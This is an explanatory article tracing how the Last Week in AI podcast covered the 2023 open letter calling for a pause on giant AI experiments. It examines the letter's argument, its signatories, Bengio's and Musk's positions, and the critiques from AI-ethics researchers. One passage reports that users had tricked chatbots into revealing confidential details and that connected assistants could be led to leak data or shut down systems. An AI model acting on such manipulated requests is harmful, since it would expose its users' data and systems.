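# Last Week in AI on the 2023 Open Letter to Pause Giant AI Experiments

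## The podcast and the episodes that took up the letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter", which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Last Week in AI*, a podcast whose two hosts review the week's AI news, discussed the letter in episode 116, on 31 March, and covered related stories in April. The letter started arguments about what signing it meant, the objections of researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems, and whether a pause could have worked.

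The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, including AI. Akhil (2023) announced the letter to more than 25,000 subscribers in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. The same issue covered the latest UN climate report and two documents from 1945, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists of the atomic bomb project urged restraint in using the bomb. Akhil presented the two documents as relevant today, so FLI evidently saw them as a precedent for researchers who try to slow down their own field.

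OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A training run is the long computation that produces such a model. The developer feeds in a very large body of text, and the computer gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of that text. The letter concerned only training, so a lab that complied could have gone on selling GPT-4 or anything weaker.

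The letter was public by the early hours of 29 March, when Stein-Perlman (2023) posted its opening text and a link on an online forum in *FLI open letter*. Episode 116 came out two days later, on the same day as FLI's newsletter. The hosts therefore had very little time to see how the field would react.

### The programme and its hosts

*Last Week in AI* came out of Skynet Today, a website that covered AI news for general readers. Castbox, a podcast directory, still lists the site as the podcast's author. In the podcast's earlier years, Andrey Kurenkov hosted it with Sharon Zhou, another AI researcher from Stanford. Episodes moved quickly through the news. The feed lists more than twenty items for the 47-minute episode 109, the last before a long break, in October 2022.

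The podcast then published nothing for four months. When it returned on 5 February 2023, the notes to Last Week in AI's *#110* (2023) promised a regular weekly schedule and an unnamed "new co-host". The hosts now sorted their stories under four headings: "Applications & Business", "Research & Advancements", "Policy & Societal Impacts" and "Art & Fun Stuff". Under most of these, they discussed one or more main stories at some length, then covered several others quickly in a "lightning round" (regularly spelled "Lighting Round" in the notes). By the end of March, episodes lasted more than an hour and a half, about twice as long as in October.

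Kurenkov and Jeremie Harris very probably hosted episode 116, with Harris as the new co-host of February. The episode's notes give no names, but from #117, one week later, the notes advertise "Jeremie's new book", Harris's *Quantum Physics Made Me Do It*. Kurenkov and Harris introduce themselves as the two hosts in the transcript of #146, from December 2023, and they were still presenting the podcast in June 2026, when it reached number 248. Guests sometimes stand in, but when Jon Krohn, who presents a data science podcast, co-hosted #130 in July 2023, the notes named him.

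Kurenkov told listeners in December 2023 that he had finished a Stanford doctorate in AI earlier that year and now worked at a generative AI startup, so when the letter came out he was either finishing the degree or had just finished it. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, an AI safety company that works with people in national security. Introducing himself in a later episode, he said the company's subjects included export controls, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and weaponisation, and he described AI as a technology that might resemble weapons of mass destruction or help someone build them.

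Harris's job is poor evidence of what he thought of a pause or said about it at the time, because people who shared his worries disagreed about the letter. Some objected that it asked for too little.

### What survives of the episodes

Most of the easily available information about these episodes is in their show notes, which list the stories and sometimes give the minute at which each begins. The notes show which stories the hosts chose and where they placed them, but not what they argued about them.

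No transcript that would settle the matter seems to be in circulation for the weeks in question. Of the eleven episodes from #110 to #120, only #111 has a transcript link in the podcast's feed. Metacast, a podcast app that carries transcripts of later episodes, has only the notes and audio for Last Week in AI's *#116* (2023). A listing with the Last Week in AI notes also includes a video version of #118. Anyone who wants to quote Kurenkov or Harris on the letter has to listen to the audio.

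Listeners' comments sometimes show some of what the hosts discussed. Under episode #119, one listener complains that the hosts talked about Midjourney and Stability AI, two rival makers of image generators, as if they were one company. Episode #116 has no comments on the programme's own page.

Most entries in the notes are headlines that the hosts copied from the news outlets they were about to discuss. The line in #118 about a call for "bombing data centers" links to Futurism, and the one about a pause benefiting China links to Business Insider. Neither phrase is the hosts' own. The episode titles are closer to their wording, and the title of #116 uses the phrase "petition to pause AI", a looser name for what FLI had called an open letter.

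A text newsletter, also called *Last Week in AI*, is easy to confuse with the podcast because they share a website. The site has separate sections for news, editorials and the podcast, and the hosts post their episode notes there, as they did for Last Week in AI number 110. Their selections differ, however, and the hosts' standard greeting sends listeners to the newsletter for articles that they "did not cover in this episode". A story's inclusion in the podcast therefore doesn't show whether the newsletter ran it. It is unclear whether a text issue from that week discussed the letter, and this account covers only the podcast.

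### From episode 116 to episode 120

The table lists the five episodes from the letter's publication to the end of April, with the stories related to the letter. Start times are in brackets for the two episodes whose notes include them.

| Episode | Date (2023) | Length | Stories that bear on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 31 March | 1:38:30 | Main stories: an OpenAI co-founder on the company's retreat from open research; the pause letter. Quick round: fear of AI in San Francisco |
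| 117 | 7 April | 1:36:59 | No story names the letter. Main stories: "The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be"; the EU's AI Act explained |
| 118 | 14 April | 1:42:48 | Main stories: a call to bomb data centres; whether researchers can make AI "principled". Quick round: Eric Schmidt on a pause and China |
| 119 | 23 April | 1:36:10 | Main stories: a "realistic roadmap" for keeping AI companies in check (1:00:50); China's proposed rules for generative AI (1:07:00). Quick round: researchers who fear a "nuclear-level catastrophe" (1:13:00) |
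| 120 | 29 April | 1:48:33 | Draft of the EU's AI Act (1:22:02); "AI Simply Needs a Kill Switch" (1:34:30); Anthropic's call for $15 million for government risk assessment (1:39:35) |

Episode #115, on 26 March, opened with GPT-4, five days before the letter came up on the podcast. The hosts also discussed a claim by Microsoft researchers that the model showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Other stories in the episode included a statement of views on AI safety from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Microsoft's decision to lay off one of its responsible-AI teams. The hosts had already covered AI risk in February, when they discussed an article headed "Only you can stop an AI apocalypse".

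Last Week in AI's *#116* (2023) covered the letter as one of two main stories under "Policy & Societal Impacts". The headline put the number of signatories, "1,100+ notable signatories", before the request itself. The preceding story quoted an OpenAI co-founder saying of the company's earlier habit of sharing its research openly, "We were wrong". The next story, the first in the quick round, was about people in San Francisco who wonder when AI will kill everyone. The three stories make sense in that order, with a leading lab becoming more secretive, outsiders asking the labs to stop, and some of the labs' neighbours being frightened, though the hosts may not have made this connection aloud.

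The episode opened with plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, then turned to the chip maker Nvidia before reaching the letter. The business section always came first in this period, so this order is little evidence of how important the hosts thought the letter was. Their decision to make it a main story, when they could have put it in the quick round, is stronger evidence.

The notes for #116 have no start times, but those for Last Week in AI's *#119* (2023) do, which allows a rough estimate of how long the hosts spent on the letter. The two episodes are similar, with 20 stories in 99 minutes and 21 stories in 96. In #119, each main story in the business, research and policy sections took six to eleven minutes, while quick-round items took about one and a half to five and a half. If the hosts kept a similar pace in March, they spent roughly six to eleven minutes on the letter. That is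 enough time for a summary and an exchange of views, but hardly enough for a close reading of the letter and its critics.

A week later the letter had dropped out of the headlines. The business section of #117 covered Google and its sister company DeepMind joining forces to catch up with OpenAI, so the race the letter was meant to interrupt was going on as before. The policy section had an explainer on the AI Act, the European Union's planned AI law, and a quick item on the US Federal Trade Commission's review of competition in AI.

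The argument over a pause returned in episode 118. Its first policy story covered Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought the letter was too weak and wanted something far more drastic than a six-month pause. The quick round, a smaller slot, covered Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who opposed a pause because he thought China would gain from it. The Schmidt headline is the only one in the four April episodes that mentions pausing AI development. The headlines of #117 and #118 do not mention the AI-ethics researchers, whose objections had been public since the end of March.

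In April the hosts also covered Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory. Episode #118 had a quick item on his generative AI project at Twitter, for which he had bought thousands of specialised chips, and #119 had one on his new AI company, X.AI. The X.AI item ran for about five and a half minutes, longer than any other quick-round item in that episode. These projects gave listeners who remembered #116 some reason to wonder how sincere he had been in signing the letter.

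By the end of the month the policy stories were mostly about governments. In #119 the hosts gave about six minutes each to the roadmap for restraining AI companies and to China's draft rules. In Last Week in AI's *#120* (2023) they gave under five minutes to the draft of the EU's AI Act, about five to the "kill switch" article and a little over two to Anthropic's request for public money. The title of #120 includes "EU Act passed", which is an overstatement, since the headline in the episode was about lawmakers passing a draft. These stories could all have arisen without the letter, and the EU had been working on its Act for years. They are relevant to the letter because they concern the slower alternative to it, in which governments make rules while the labs continue training.

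Within six weeks of the letter, safety had become a regular part of the section headings in the podcast's notes. The policy section was called "Policy & Societal Impacts" up to #118, "Policy & Safety & Societal Impacts" in #119, "AI Safety, Policy & Societal Impacts" in the version of #120 on the newsletter's site, and "Policy & Safety" from #121. The letter may have contributed to the change, but so may the general news that spring, or the fact that one of the hosts worked on AI safety for a living.

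The hosts kept covering such warnings after April. In episode 121, in early May, they spent more than seven minutes on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, listing it under business. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted to speak about the dangers of AI. In episode 125, in June, they spent about three minutes of the quick round on a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction, signed by leading researchers and company heads. They had probably spent at least twice that long on the pause letter, which was a main story.

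## What the letter asked for and who signed it

The letter is only a few paragraphs long. Set out as premises, the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems that compete with humans at general tasks can pose profound risks to society, as the leading labs themselves admit.
2. A change on that scale calls for planning and care to match.
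3. The labs are not providing it. They are racing each other to build systems that nobody, including the people who build them, can understand, predict or reliably control.
4. Whether society should run such risks is not a decision for "unelected tech leaders".
5. Labs should therefore develop powerful AI only when there is good reason to be confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the stronger that confidence has to be.
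6. Nobody can be that confident yet, so the labs should stop.

FLI never wrote the sixth step in quite that form. It relied on OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important for outsiders to review future systems before training begins, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the computing power they use. FLI wrote that this point had arrived. Outside review and slower growth are both milder than a halt, so OpenAI's statement supports less than FLI took from it.

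To support the claim that AI systems already compete with humans, FLI cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the Microsoft paper about "sparks" of general intelligence, which the podcast had covered in #115. Both companies stood to gain if GPT-4 looked impressive.

FLI also asked readers whether machines should flood the world's information channels with propaganda, whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, whether they should build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Someone worried about disinformation could share the concern behind the first question while finding the last two far-fetched. This breadth probably attracted more signatories, but it also makes it harder to tell which concerns each of them shared.

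FLI asked for an immediate, public and verifiable pause of at least six months that included all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it said governments should impose a moratorium.

Labs and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing the work. Any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. FLI cited the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent, but these require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a much lower bar. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track the most capable systems and the largest stocks of computing power, and watermark synthetic material. Other requests were auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions that could cope with the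 economic and political disruption from AI.

Nobody could do all that in six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded this about the governance work in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but hoped that a pause would at least build the political will for it. The letter has no rule for what happens after six months. If the fifth premise is right, the labs should stay paused until the protocols exist and work, which makes the request much larger than "six months" suggests.

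In the same FAQ, FLI stressed that the pause was narrow. It did not cover products already on sale or most AI research and development. Only a "very small pool" of developers could train anything beyond GPT-4, though it was far from clear what would count as beyond it. The ChatGPT plugins discussed at the start of episode 116 could still have gone ahead.

### Counting the names

The figure of more than 1,100 signatories in the notes to episode 116 came from a TechCrunch headline. Fortune (2023) gave the same figure on 29 March and named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, among the prominent signatories. A day later, *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) put the count above 1,200. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their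 research* put it above 1,800 by Friday 31 March.

On that same Friday, Akhil told readers of FLI's newsletter that over 30,000 people had signed. Both figures can be right. Probably the reporters counted only the names on display and FLI counted everyone who had filled in the form. The FAQ lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, but FLI kept updating that page after 31 March, so the date of those figures is uncertain.

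The highest figure comes from two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), who wrote in *Why They're Worried* that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later gave lower figures. It reported "more than 30,000" in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and Aguirre (2024) gave the same figure in *The Pause Letter* a year after the letter came out. In August 2026 the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810. Perhaps the 50,000 included names that FLI had not yet checked and later removed, or perhaps it was a mistake. Either way, 31,810 is the better number for the finished list. Confusingly, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported more than 50,000 signatories for a different FLI letter, the 2025 one on superintelligence.

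The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI kept it under embargo until it was published in the night of 28 to 29 March. According to Struckman and Kupiec, FLI had collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication, so the text was probably finished on 22 March. FLI still counts the six months from that date and marked their end on 22 September.

Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people "incorrectly and maliciously" added others to the list before FLI was ready. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top, but not for the thousands further down. The page has an address for reporting wrong signatures. This was an embarrassing start for a campaign that wanted labs to make their own conduct verifiable, but it did little damage to the letter's case, because the letter's authority came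 from a few hundred well-known researchers and executives.

### What a signature meant

Even a genuine signature doesn't show that the signer wanted a pause. Apart from a few experts and heads of AI non-profits whom FLI consulted, the signatories had no part in the drafting and first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign the finished text. A signatory might have wanted the pause, or might have shared FLI's fears but thought a pause was the wrong remedy. Others might have shared neither the fears nor the wish for a pause, and signed because a letter with famous names on it would get attention.

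Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know which of these it was. For a course at MIT in the spring of 2023, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 signatories in person, and others filled in a form with separate questions on whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them approved the way the paper represented them.

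Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Some did want the pause. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everyone breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than FLI and opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4. He thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop.

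Other signatories are much harder to count as supporters. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the main signatories gave the letter a chance of public impact. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

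The signatories did agree that AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted to get someone's attention. Some hoped to reach developers, who might welcome an excuse for caution. Reiner thought the letter gave them "some cover". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Nearly everyone hoped to reach the public. Their worries included disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and people's emotional attachment to chatbots, most of which have little to do with extinction.

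This sample is small and leans towards people whom FLI had approached personally, so it is a poor guide to the tens of thousands who came across the letter online. Hindsight may also have affected some answers. Nearly all the replies date from 20 April to 8 May, when it was fairly clear that no lab was going to stop, and few people like to admit that they expected otherwise. But hindsight can't explain why Vardi and Baeza-Yates said they had signed a text they disagreed with, since admitting that wouldn't improve their reputations. At the very least, a signature is weak evidence that the signer wanted a pause, and weaker evidence that they feared extinction.

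### Bengio's reasons and Musk's

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind systems like GPT-4. FLI consulted him and other experts on the draft. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained why he signed. He wrote that progress had sped up unexpectedly, and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He also wrote that commercial competition since ChatGPT had been rewarding the least careful companies, and he feared that companies would give up the openness of the previous decade.

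Bengio's main fears were about people. He thought it likely that malicious or careless users would do great damage with these tools in the coming years, and that control of the tools would concentrate power in a way that threatened democracy. He rejected the idea that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and pointed out that the letter made no such claim. He also did not embrace "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, because harms to people alive today are more certain. He supported the request, though he saw only a "slim" hope that companies would heed it, and he partly accepted FLI's reasons. He added that signing did not commit him to anything else his fellow signatories had said.

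He had some reason to add that, because Musk had signed the letter. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest early donor. He left its board in 2018, and by early 2023 he was publicly attacking it as a profit-seeking company under Microsoft's control. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to FLI. Reuters at first called it the primary donor, then corrected the story. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and called it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down his competitors.

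Musk seems to have published no explanation comparable to Bengio's, so people judged his motives by his interests and by what he did next. Within about two weeks, the news was covering the chips for his Twitter project. By 18 April he was promising a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). The hosts had called his company X.AI, but the notes to Last Week in AI's *#130* (2023) correct the name to xAI.

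None of this broke the terms of the letter, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk had no such system. Mostaque was in a similar position. The first story in Last Week in AI #119 was a new open-source language model from Stability AI, released less than a month after he signed as its chief executive. Still, pausing the most advanced work benefits developers who are behind, even if six months is too short to catch up, as FLI argued about rival countries. Musk may have been sincere and built his own lab because he expected nobody to stop, and his conduct in April fits that explanation about as well as the cynical one.

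### Where the two men went next

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction that the hosts discussed in #125. The one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no request to stop anything, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and go on training. Because it made only one claim, signatories also had much less to disagree with. Bengio signed it, but Musk's name was not on the list when the statement came out.

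Two months later, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that he and his fellow prize-winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had revised their estimates of when AI would match humans' broad mental abilities. They had once thought it was decades or even centuries away. His emphasis had shifted considerably since March, when he had stressed the uncertainty of the longer-term risks.

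Musk became one of the developers the letter had addressed. The Grok models from his company xAI went well beyond GPT-4. In February 2025 he bid for OpenAI, a main story in Last Week in AI's *#200* (2025), and that spring xAI bought X, according to Last Week in AI's *#206* (2025). Early in 2026 he reorganised xAI as senior staff left and it merged with SpaceX, according to The Information's *Musk Restructures xAI Team Amid Senior Departures, SpaceX Merger*.

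Musk's dispute with OpenAI went to trial that spring, and Last Week in AI put the result, "Musk Loses", in the title of episode 246. According to The Artificial Intelligence Show, another weekly podcast, he also agreed during the trial to a computing deal with Anthropic, which he had been calling "evil" two weeks earlier. He is no longer among the outsiders asking the labs to wait, whatever he now thinks of the danger.

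Bengio moved the other way and in 2025 signed FLI's statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which had 134,015 signatures by August 2026. It calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific agreement that the technology is safe and controllable, and strong public support. This addresses the seventh-month problem by setting conditions for ending the prohibition instead of a time limit. Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence in the US Senate, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

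In October 2026, Bengio addressed staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, in a post titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". When he signed the pause letter, he suspected that many people at these companies hoped for regulation that would let them be more careful without falling behind.

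## The criticism from AI-ethics researchers

Some of the letter's sharpest critics were researchers whose work FLI had cited in it. The first entry in its footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, a paper on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They argued that the race to build ever larger models was already doing harm, because it used a great deal of energy and needed more text than anyone could check for prejudice. They also argued that a model learns how words combine without any access to their meaning. They called it a "stochastic parrot" and thought people were wrong to take its fluent output for somebody's considered words.

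Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's four named authors, in the dispute over it. The other two, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, were linguists at the University of Washington. On 31 March 2023, the day episode 116 came out, all four replied to FLI in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

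### Harms now and harms later

The four researchers argued that companies should be held accountable for the harm AI systems do today, because it results from how companies build and use them. In their view, FLI had instead drawn attention to imaginary machine minds, which made the products look more impressive and their makers less responsible. The researchers concluded that governments should regulate the companies now.

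The researchers had three kinds of harm in mind, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media spreading prejudice and making information less reliable, and a few people gaining more power over everyone else. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* gives examples such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

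FLI didn't deny any of this, so the dispute is about whether its letter ignored it. The letter doesn't mention bias, discrimination, copyright, energy use or the people who label training data. It does mention propaganda and lost jobs, and its objection to "unelected tech leaders" is close to the critics' complaint about concentrated power. The four were right about bias, data and labour, but they overstated the case on media and power.

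The Future of Life Institute filled most of the gap in its FAQ. It listed discrimination, effects on workers and environmental damage among harms that "merit work to solve", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. The FAQ has the same date as the critics' statement, but FLI kept editing it, so it may have added this answer later. In any case, many more people probably read the letter than the FAQ.

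The critics' stronger claim was that worrying about future catastrophe leaves less attention for present harm. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". FLI replied that the two challenges are not mutually exclusive. That is true in principle, but attention and money are limited, and neither side measured whether concern about one was reducing what the other received. The signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried mostly about disinformation, fraud and jobs, so they used the letter partly to draw attention to present harms.

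People who accept that attention is limited can still disagree about how to divide it. Geoffrey Hinton thinks the threat of digital intelligence replacing humans is more serious than bias and discrimination, though he thinks those need urgent action too. He is weighing an enormous but uncertain loss against smaller, certain ones. The critics would reply that people have been promising or warning of thinking machines for decades, while the wrongful arrests have already happened.

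The four also attributed FLI's priorities to longtermism, which they called "a dangerous ideology". Longtermism may explain why FLI wrote the letter, but that doesn't refute the letter's argument. Human extinction within a few decades would kill people who are alive now, so a person can fear it without any view about the far future. Bengio signed the letter but distanced himself from longtermism.

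Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work FLI cited in the same footnote, also criticised the letter. She thinks AI can worsen existential threats such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence, but she also told Reuters that other important risks "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

### Minds and their makers

The phrase "powerful digital minds" particularly annoyed the four researchers. The Future of Life Institute can't defend it as a forecast, because it wrote that labs were already racing "to develop and deploy" such minds. The institute also cited the Stochastic Parrots paper for the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The paper describes serious risks to society, but argues that these systems understand nothing.

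However, FLI's case for stopping would be just as strong if the labs were building "systems", rather than "minds", that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control. Bender and colleagues had made a related complaint when they warned of datasets "too large to document" after the fact. A company that doesn't know what data its model learned from will struggle to predict what the model will do.

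The four also thought that talk of minds shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They wrote that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". FLI's language does sometimes shift responsibility this way. In the letter, "machines" flood the information channels and "AI" will cause political disruption, with no mention of companies. But FLI addressed its demands to the labs and asked for liability law and regulators with real powers, which would hold companies responsible.

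The letter calls for "liability for AI-caused harm" but doesn't say who should be liable. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes a passage in which the four researchers explicitly said that builders should be accountable for what their products produce.

An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, extends the complaint to doomsday talk in general. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings the industry investment and weakens the case for regulation. Eric Schmidt's objection to a pause, which the podcast covered in #118, is an example, since he feared that China would gain. But Schmidt was arguing against the letter, and FLI used the same frightening image to ask for more regulation,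 so the image doesn't always help the companies.

### Misinformation, jobs and safety

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, replied to the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on their blog, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety are three of AI's main risks, but thought FLI had picked the wrong version of each.

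On misinformation, they took FLI to mean deliberate propaganda. They answered that the hard part of propaganda is getting people to see false stories, not writing them. Models good enough to write such stories had been freely available for some time, but no prominent campaign had used them. They worried more about people trusting chatbots when they shouldn't. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. This is a good example, but FLI had asked about "propaganda and untruth", and "untruth" describes CNET's mistakes reasonably well.

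FLI's question about automating "all the jobs" was easier to criticize. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to move power from workers to a few companies. Image generators had used artists' work without payment, and the workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. A pause on new training would not help either group. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and FLI's letter has no equivalent proposal.

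On safety, they pointed out that users had already got nearly every chatbot to reveal confidential details by wording requests cleverly. Once a chatbot can read someone's email or run programs, the same trick could leak private data or shut down systems. They were right that these attacks needed no model stronger than GPT-4, but they were less fair to FLI. It had asked labs to make "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer and more robust, which would include stopping such attacks.

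Narayanan and Kapoor also called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises what it attacks. If people believe a model is dangerously powerful, its maker has a good excuse to keep it secret, which makes it harder for outside researchers to look for faults. OpenAI had given the danger of misuse as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

Neither of them denied that long-term dangers are real. Narayanan called FLI's questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense", according to Techdirt, but also described them as "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to distract from present harm. He can hold both views only if his complaint is about timing and motive. On that reading, the dispute with FLI is mostly about how soon the dangers might arrive.

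### Where the critics and FLI agreed

The four researchers said they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including labelling and watermarking synthetic media. They said they had proposed these in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. "Proposed" is a little strong for watermarking, since in the paper they only asked whether developers could watermark generated text and whether any policy could regulate its use, without answering either question.

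Both sides wanted binding rules and outside scrutiny of the companies. The critics specifically wanted a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models. FLI asked for audits, certification and the tracking of large pools of computing power, but its letter did not ask companies to publish their training data. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to start from product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

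The critics and FLI also agreed, more surprisingly, about the size of models. In a 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues asked "How big is too big?" and urged researchers to plan carefully before building and to explore directions other than ever larger models. Two years later FLI wanted labs to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", so someone who had read only the paper might have expected its authors to sign the letter.

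The researchers refused partly because they thought a pause would leave the direction of AI development unquestioned. They wrote that the race was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They also disliked FLI's talk of giving society time to "adapt", because they thought companies should adapt to society. This criticism fits the six-month request better than the rest of the letter, where FLI wrote that society had stopped other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, and that powerful AI should wait until people are confident it is safe.

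### The charge of exaggeration since 2023

In March 2023 the critics had good reason to distrust the phrase "human-competitive at general tasks". FLI's evidence for it came from OpenAI and Microsoft, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a high score on the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job. But language models have become far more capable since then, and the phrase fits them much better than it fitted GPT-4. FLI's statement in its FAQ that nobody knew the upper limit of these systems proved more accurate over the next three years than the suggestion that the letter was promoting otherworldly tools.

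The Stochastic Parrots paper also draws on test results that are now dated. Other researchers had altered language-understanding tests to remove accidental clues, and showed that BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, and other models of its generation had been relying on those clues. Those models' failures are weak evidence about GPT-4 and even weaker evidence about its successors.

The paper's theoretical argument, that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, is harder to test. Bender defended her side in *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a Computer History Museum debate about whether chatbots really understand. Her opponent was Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of the "sparks" paper that FLI had cited, who by then worked for OpenAI. The case for a pause depends much more on what a model can do than on whether it understands, because a model can do a lot of useful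 or dangerous work while people still disagree about its understanding.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She thinks companies benefit when people group chatbots with programs that predict protein shapes, because the success of one lends credibility to the other. Her warning about the term is fair, but it isn't evidence that any particular system is weak.

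The critics' views have since diverged somewhat. Salvaggio (2026), who calls the parrot analogy "increasingly contested", notes that Bender and Mitchell both published updates this year. Mitchell's is titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". The original phrase applied only to language models, so Mitchell may be correcting a misuse of it without retracting anything. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor now compare AI to electricity and insist that calling it "normal" technology "is not to understate its impact". They still reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

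Gebru and Bender have kept to their position. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) talked to Gebru about data centres and their environmental impact, and asked whether the story of superintelligence was a marketing scheme for seizing resources. When Anthropic went public that same month, Bender again warned that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks, according to The Seattle Focal's *UW's Emily Bender* (2026). Their argument about who pays for AI and who profits still applies if the systems work, and is if anything more pressing then.

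### Two stories in episode 119

Episode 119, on 23 April, included two policy stories from opposite sides of this dispute, one about a "realistic roadmap" for getting AI companies in check and the other about a "nuclear-level catastrophe". According to the episode's timestamps, the hosts spent about three minutes on the catastrophe story, half as long as on the roadmap. Their opinion of the ethicists' criticism is unknown.

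The roadmap was very probably the one that the AI Now Institute published that April. Its central proposal was to make companies show that their products do no harm, instead of making the public prove harm. FLI's letter would similarly require labs to justify their confidence before building a powerful system. But AI Now also wanted to use competition law against the largest companies, and it distrusted audits as the main remedy, while FLI put them near the centre of its plan.

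The "nuclear-level" figure came from a mid-2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. It reached the news through Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report on AI. Of the 480 people who took part in the survey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

"A third of researchers" therefore gets the proportion right but describes the respondents too broadly, since they came from one branch of AI and had chosen to answer. They were also judging whether such a catastrophe was plausible, which is a much lower bar than expecting one. Still, they answered before ChatGPT existed, and many worked in Bender's own field, so the fear of catastrophe did not come only from FLI or the companies that spring.

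## Whether a six-month pause could have worked

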